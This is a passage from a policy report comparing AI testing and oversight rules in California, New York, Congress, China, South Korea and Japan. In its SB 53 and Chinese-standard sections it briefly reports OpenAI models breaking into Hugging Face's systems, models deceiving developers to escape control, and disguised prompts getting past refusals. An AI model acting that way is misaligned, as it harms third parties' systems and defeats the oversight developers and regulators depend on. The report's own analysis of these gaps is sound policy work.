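| A large developer publishes a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Whether the framework exists and the developer follows it, but the developer chooses its own thresholds |
| When it releases a new frontier model, it summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators | Whether the summary is false or misleading, but no outside evaluation has to take place |
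| It sends the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally | Whether the summaries arrive, but officials have no duty to test the models |
| Any frontier developer reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Whether the developer reported an incident, if officials hear of it some other way |

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, this is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. That may be its best way to verify compliance, because employees can see when a company ignores its own framework.

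SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out such laws, that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to avoid both problems by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

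So far, SB 53 does more to support trust in developers than verification of their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the law risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". For example, a developer could publish a framework that promises to test each model for help with biological weapons, and then run a weak test. The developer would have kept its promise, and an official who read only the summary might be unable to tell that the test was weak.

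SB 53's incident reporting rules also have gaps that could exclude a serious near miss. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July hurt nobody, so that part of the definition would not cover them. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

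Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and to build up the state's capacity for evaluation. They call the law a first step. One of them has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives companies' reports, both of which have a stake in the outcome. Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI. The report's criticisms are similar to those of the law's outside critics, though, so these ties are less likely to have shaped its conclusions.

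According to the report, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The shorter deadline will help officials respond, and a dedicated office could develop the expertise to question what companies send it. Neither measure helps much if the developer doesn't notice the incident, and Anthropic missed one when it first searched its records.

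### Licensing private verifiers

Some people want states to license private organisations to check AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. British and American officials test some models, so "entirely" is too strong, but the claim is close to true for evidence the public can read.

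California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a different route:

1. A private organisation would submit a plan to the attorney general for assessing AI and reducing its risks.
2. If the plan was good enough, the attorney general would license the organisation as a verifier.
3. Developers could choose to have the verifier certify their models.
4. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.
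5. The attorney general could withdraw the licence if, for instance, the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

The bill did not pass that year. Its main advantage is that verifiers could improve their tests without waiting for legislators, and the protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to take part. It would also assign someone to supervise the assessors, which New York City's hiring law does not do.

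The scheme's weakness is that developers choose and pay the verifier, just as Enron chose and paid its auditor. If one verifier is stricter than another and both offer the same legal protection, a developer has an incentive to pick the lenient one. The attorney general would need enough experts to spot the difference. A certificate based on a poor test might also defeat an injured person's claim that would otherwise have succeeded. A safer version would start with licensing and disclosure and offer legal protection only once different verifiers reached similar results on the same model.

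### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory federal rules in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

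The evaluators inside companies would resemble the METR team that already works at Anthropic with access like an employee's, except that the company could not remove them. The power to block training would go further than drug regulation in one respect, because it would apply before a finished product exists. Blocking training makes sense if the main danger comes from models that developers use internally, since tests before sale would miss them. It would also require officials to judge the risk of a model that nobody has built.

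Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic also has more experience than most companies with outside evaluators, and rules based on its practices would cost it less than they would cost others.

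But the plan would also restrict Anthropic. The waiting period would mainly slow companies that have just built a much stronger model, which are usually the leaders. Basic testing is also cheap for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad for the public, as the early aviation industry's support for certification showed.

Whether Sacks is right depends on the details of the law. If it covered only the largest developers and an independent body chose the tests, Anthropic would gain little advantage over smaller companies. His objection would be much stronger if Anthropic and its closest rivals wrote the tests. His argument is also no reason to keep the present federal framework secret, and the largest developers were the ones who got to review a draft of it.

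### Congress and the states

Congress has considered both testing requirements and limits on what states may do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Both were still proposals when the Service wrote about them in July.

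The other question is whether federal law will override, or pre-empt, state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws. By then, the Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, a harm that a tool for ranking job applicants can cause.

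Companies reasonably object to following different rules in different states, and a single federal standard could be simpler and stronger. But if Congress overrides state laws before it creates duties of its own, the few disclosure requirements developers now face could disappear. If it copies SB 53 and forbids states to go further, the national limit would be a law that its own supporters describe as a first step. A president cannot override state law by executive order alone, so the state laws stand until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

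### The five questions in the United States

| Question | Frontier models | AI for particular uses |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed test? | Only a classified one for hacking, which outsiders cannot repeat | For some uses, such as face recognition |
| Is there a standard with pass criteria? | No; the classified threshold triggers early access and does not define an acceptable risk | No general one; the FDA judges medical devices individually |
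| Are there competent assessors with access? | Partly; federal testers have access by agreement, and nobody accredits private evaluators | Partly; the FDA accredits some reviewers, but New York City's hiring auditors have no accreditation |
| Is there a legal duty or strong incentive? | No federal duty to test; California requires disclosure, as New York will from January 2027 | Yes for medical devices; elsewhere mostly the threat of lawsuits |
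| Does anyone monitor and correct products after sale? | Partly; California collects reports of some incidents, but no agency has a clear power to recall a model | Yes for medical devices and some consumer products |

The United States has the developers, some of the best evaluators and a national measurement institute, so it is better placed than most countries to produce a test that others could use. The easiest improvement would be to publish the framework, which is not classified, and let the Commerce Department's centre release its unclassified results again. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and other developers and laboratories could then try to repeat the tests.

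## China, South Korea and Japan: state filing and new AI laws

Unlike the European Union, Britain, Singapore and the United States, China has published a test with numerical pass marks for public chatbots. Chinese officials also try out many services themselves before launch. South Korea has a general AI law in force but suspended its fines for the first year, and Japan's AI law contains no fines.

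### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that, under Article 17, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to most chatbots and image generators that the public can use.

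Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together the procedure in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. Bit Wise is a pseudonym, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another, but the usual sequence appears to be:

1. The company makes an "algorithm filing", an older procedure that is largely a formality.
2. It tests its own service and submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
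3. It gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, accounts for trying out the model. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
4. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
5. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

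A company therefore can't formally fail, though it may repeat the third and fourth steps for a long time. The wait is usually two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the double filing is still in place.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call a filed model instead of running their own, had completed a simpler local registration. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A service must display its model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can check that it has completed the process.

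Scholars disagree about whether this is a registry or a licence. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes companies merely registering their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading fits the lawyers' accounts better. The state makes the company produce test evidence and can keep the product off the market, and together these meet Carpenter's definition of approval regulation. Enforcement also extends to app stores. 解 and 赵 report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT in July 2023 because they lacked Chinese permits.

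The system covers almost only generative AI services offered to the public. ChinaTalk notes that the system excludes AI that companies use internally, unpublished research and overseas operations. It probably wouldn't cover a recruitment firm's private tool for ranking candidates. X-ray software has to meet China's separate rules for medical devices.

### The test and its pass marks

The test is in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The text, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks and tells developers to build three banks of questions:

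| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample to test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable under each method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse 15 of the 300 it should answer.

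The third bank is a sensible addition because a model could pass the second test by refusing anything sensitive. The developer must therefore also ask it ordinary questions on sensitive subjects, such as China's history, ethnic groups and political system, and show that it replies. Developers must update all three banks at least monthly, which keeps the questions from going stale. They must also reassess the model after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define which updates are important.

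Training data must also meet pass marks. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The standard is recommended and doesn't bind companies by itself, but it states that it supports filing, which companies need to do. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft, calls compliance necessary but not sufficient, since officials also run their own tests. It adds that provincial offices often ask for more than the written minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that put the number of questions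 at 20,000 to 70,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by December 2025 specialised agencies were helping companies to pass.

### What the Chinese test measures

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
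| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Because the 90% threshold applies to the whole sample, not to each risk, the minimums affect how much each risk counts toward a pass. Suppose a developer's bank has 2,000 questions, of which only the minimum 20 concern endangering someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them, and a model that got them all wrong would lose only about one percentage point. The "socialist core values" group needs at least 400 questions, a fifth of that bank, so a model that got all of those wrong would score no more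 than about 80% and fail.

For a chatbot that people ask about headaches, this is still more than the other countries require, since some of the questions must concern health and accuracy. But it is far fewer than the several thousand questions needed to support a claim about painkiller doses. The standard also includes a general instruction to improve accuracy, but the assessor only reviews documents to see whether the company has taken technical measures, and does not apply a numerical limit as for political content.

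In the first group, a good score can mean a less truthful model. For example, an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count as harming the national image. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots answered questions the authorities consider sensitive. All three strictly followed the official line, and when asked to compare "Chinese-style democracy" with Western systems, they repeated the Communist Party's rhetoric. Such answers score well under the standard, but it may not be their only cause, because companies also filter conversations after launch.

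The list doesn't include help with hacking or biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. The standard's 2024 predecessor included an instruction for developers to pay attention to such long-term dangers, including deception and self-replication. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard had dropped this reference, and the final list of risks doesn't restore it. The output test also doesn't require red teaming, so a model could refuse a blunt question but answer a disguised version of it.

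China's example weakens the argument that AI is too general to have a pass mark. About 40 organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and several universities, helped draft the Chinese standard and agreed on numbers that European committees were reluctant to set. Their job was easier because the state had already decided which content was unacceptable. A democratic government could keep the design, with its two kinds of refusal test and its monthly updates, and replace the list of risks. It would also need to add a minimum score for each serious risk and some shared questions. Each Chinese developer currently writes its own questions, so two companies that both score 95% may have taken tests of very different difficulty.

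### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers many of the same uses as the EU's. It calls an AI system "high-impact" if it works in a listed field, such as hiring, lending or medical care, and could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), a lawyer's guide for companies, explains that a business must decide before launch whether its product qualifies. A business that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

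The provider of a high-impact system has to:

- run a risk-management plan
- explain the system's results and main criteria, as far as is technically possible
- protect users
- have people supervise the system
- keep documents that show what it did about safety

Under the Act, the recruitment firm's duties for its ranking tool resemble the European ones, but without the CE marking. The firm must manage the risk of rejecting suitable applicants, but the Act sets no limit on how many it may reject and doesn't require anyone outside the firm to examine the tool.

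Certification is voluntary, but under the Act providers of high-impact AI should try to obtain it and public bodies should give preference to certified products. This preference could create demand for assessment, as Britain's Cyber Essentials does, though only among companies that sell to the state. Amendments in July 2026 added a separate procedure for confirming AI products for public procurement. 이 warns companies not to confuse this procedure with the ministry's ruling on whether a system is high-impact.

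Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, must also assess and reduce risks and set up a way to handle incidents. California uses the same threshold. For generative AI in general, the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces.

A company can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for not telling users about the AI, not appointing a required local representative or disobeying an official order. A provider with no risk-management plan would therefore face a fine only after ignoring an order to make one. The sum is trivial for a large developer, so the pressure to comply would have to come mostly from the order itself and the publicity.

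### South Korea's first year

The EU postponed its high-risk duties, whereas South Korea let its duties take effect but promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Companies had to start complying, and officials could learn from their questions. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services presents this approach as an example for other countries, although a cloud company has obvious reasons to prefer guidance to fines.

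Parts of the law are unclear. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Confusion over labels and the definition of high-impact AI persisted even though the ministry had issued detailed guidelines.

김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a more serious problem that the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised in November. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI. It might then not tell applicants about the AI, and they would have no reason to challenge the result. Kang said only that the wording leaves room for this argument, not that such banks are exempt.

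Kang also pointed out that it's unclear whether setting insurance premiums or making personnel decisions other than hiring counts as high-impact. If an employee makes the final choice after seeing an AI score, someone has to judge how much the score mattered. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness.

In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The *Electronic Times*, a Korean newspaper, reports that a ministry study group met for about eight months and drafted changes that would tidy up the Act's terms and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum. The government's new ethics principles have no legal force, and checklists for particular industries will come later (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack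 binding force, specificity*).

The grace period ends in January 2027. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it because the detailed criteria still weren't settled, the *Electronic Times* reported. Small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready. These businesses have a fair complaint about high-impact AI, where a company may not know whether the law covers it, but that is a weaker reason to delay fines for a chatbot that doesn't tell users it is a chatbot. The government could start by imposing fines for breaches of the duties that are already clear.

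### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. It mainly encourages AI. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national AI plan, and requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies involved guidance or advice. The Act creates no category of high-risk AI, requires no test and sets no fine.

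In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to fix this. Under the EU's new ban on such systems, a European authority could now order a correction and impose a fine. To do the same, Japanese officials would need to find another law that the company had broken.

In Japan, most of the detail is in voluntary guidelines for businesses, which two ministries first published in 2024. The same year, the government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute. The institute's evaluation guide lists ten things to examine, including harmful output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. It has also published a guide to red teaming and a free testing tool. A Japanese company that wants to test a chatbot can therefore use official guidance and tools, much as it could in Singapore. But the company decides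 whether to run the tests, what score is good enough and whether to tell anyone. The institute has no legal right to examine a frontier model before release.

Older laws still apply to particular products. X-ray software needs authorisation as a medical device, and since 2020 its maker has been able to agree on changes with the regulator in advance, as in the United States. The recruitment firm must obey employment and privacy law but doesn't have to test its ranking tool.

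The case for Japan's approach is that large Japanese companies often follow official guidance without the threat of a fine, because they depend on good relations with ministries and customers. American hair dryer makers also largely followed a voluntary standard, but that standard was specific and backed by the threat of recalls. Japan's guidelines are neither, and many of the models that people in Japan use come from foreign companies with weaker ties to its ministries.

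### The five questions in China, South Korea and Japan

| Question | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed test? | Partly; public generative AI has a common procedure, but each developer writes its own questions | No general one | No general one; the institute offers guides and a free tool |
| Is there a standard with pass criteria? | Yes for public generative AI, mostly on prohibited content | No general one | No general one |
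| Are there competent assessors with access? | Partly; officials get access before launch, but their methods are secret | Partly; certification exists, but few systems have to undergo it | Partly; the institute has expertise but no right of access |
| Is there a legal duty or strong incentive? | Yes for public generative AI | Yes, with small fines suspended until January 2027 | Only under older laws, such as those for medical devices |
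| Does anyone monitor and correct products after sale? | Partly; authorities can have services removed, but new model versions don't appear in the registry | Yes in law; the ministry can investigate and order corrections | Partly; officials can investigate and advise, and product regulators can do more |

There is too little public evidence to judge several of these answers. China publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many services officials held back or learn why. The best accounts of the officials' own tests date from 2024, when lawyers said the procedure kept changing. CSET, the American research centre that translated the Chinese standard, says it's unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

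In South Korea, the 461 queries show what confused companies but not how many complied, and a year without fines couldn't show whether fines work. Japan is the hardest to assess because its companies don't have to report whether they follow the guidelines. A low number of known failures there could mean that the voluntary system works or that nobody is recording the failures.
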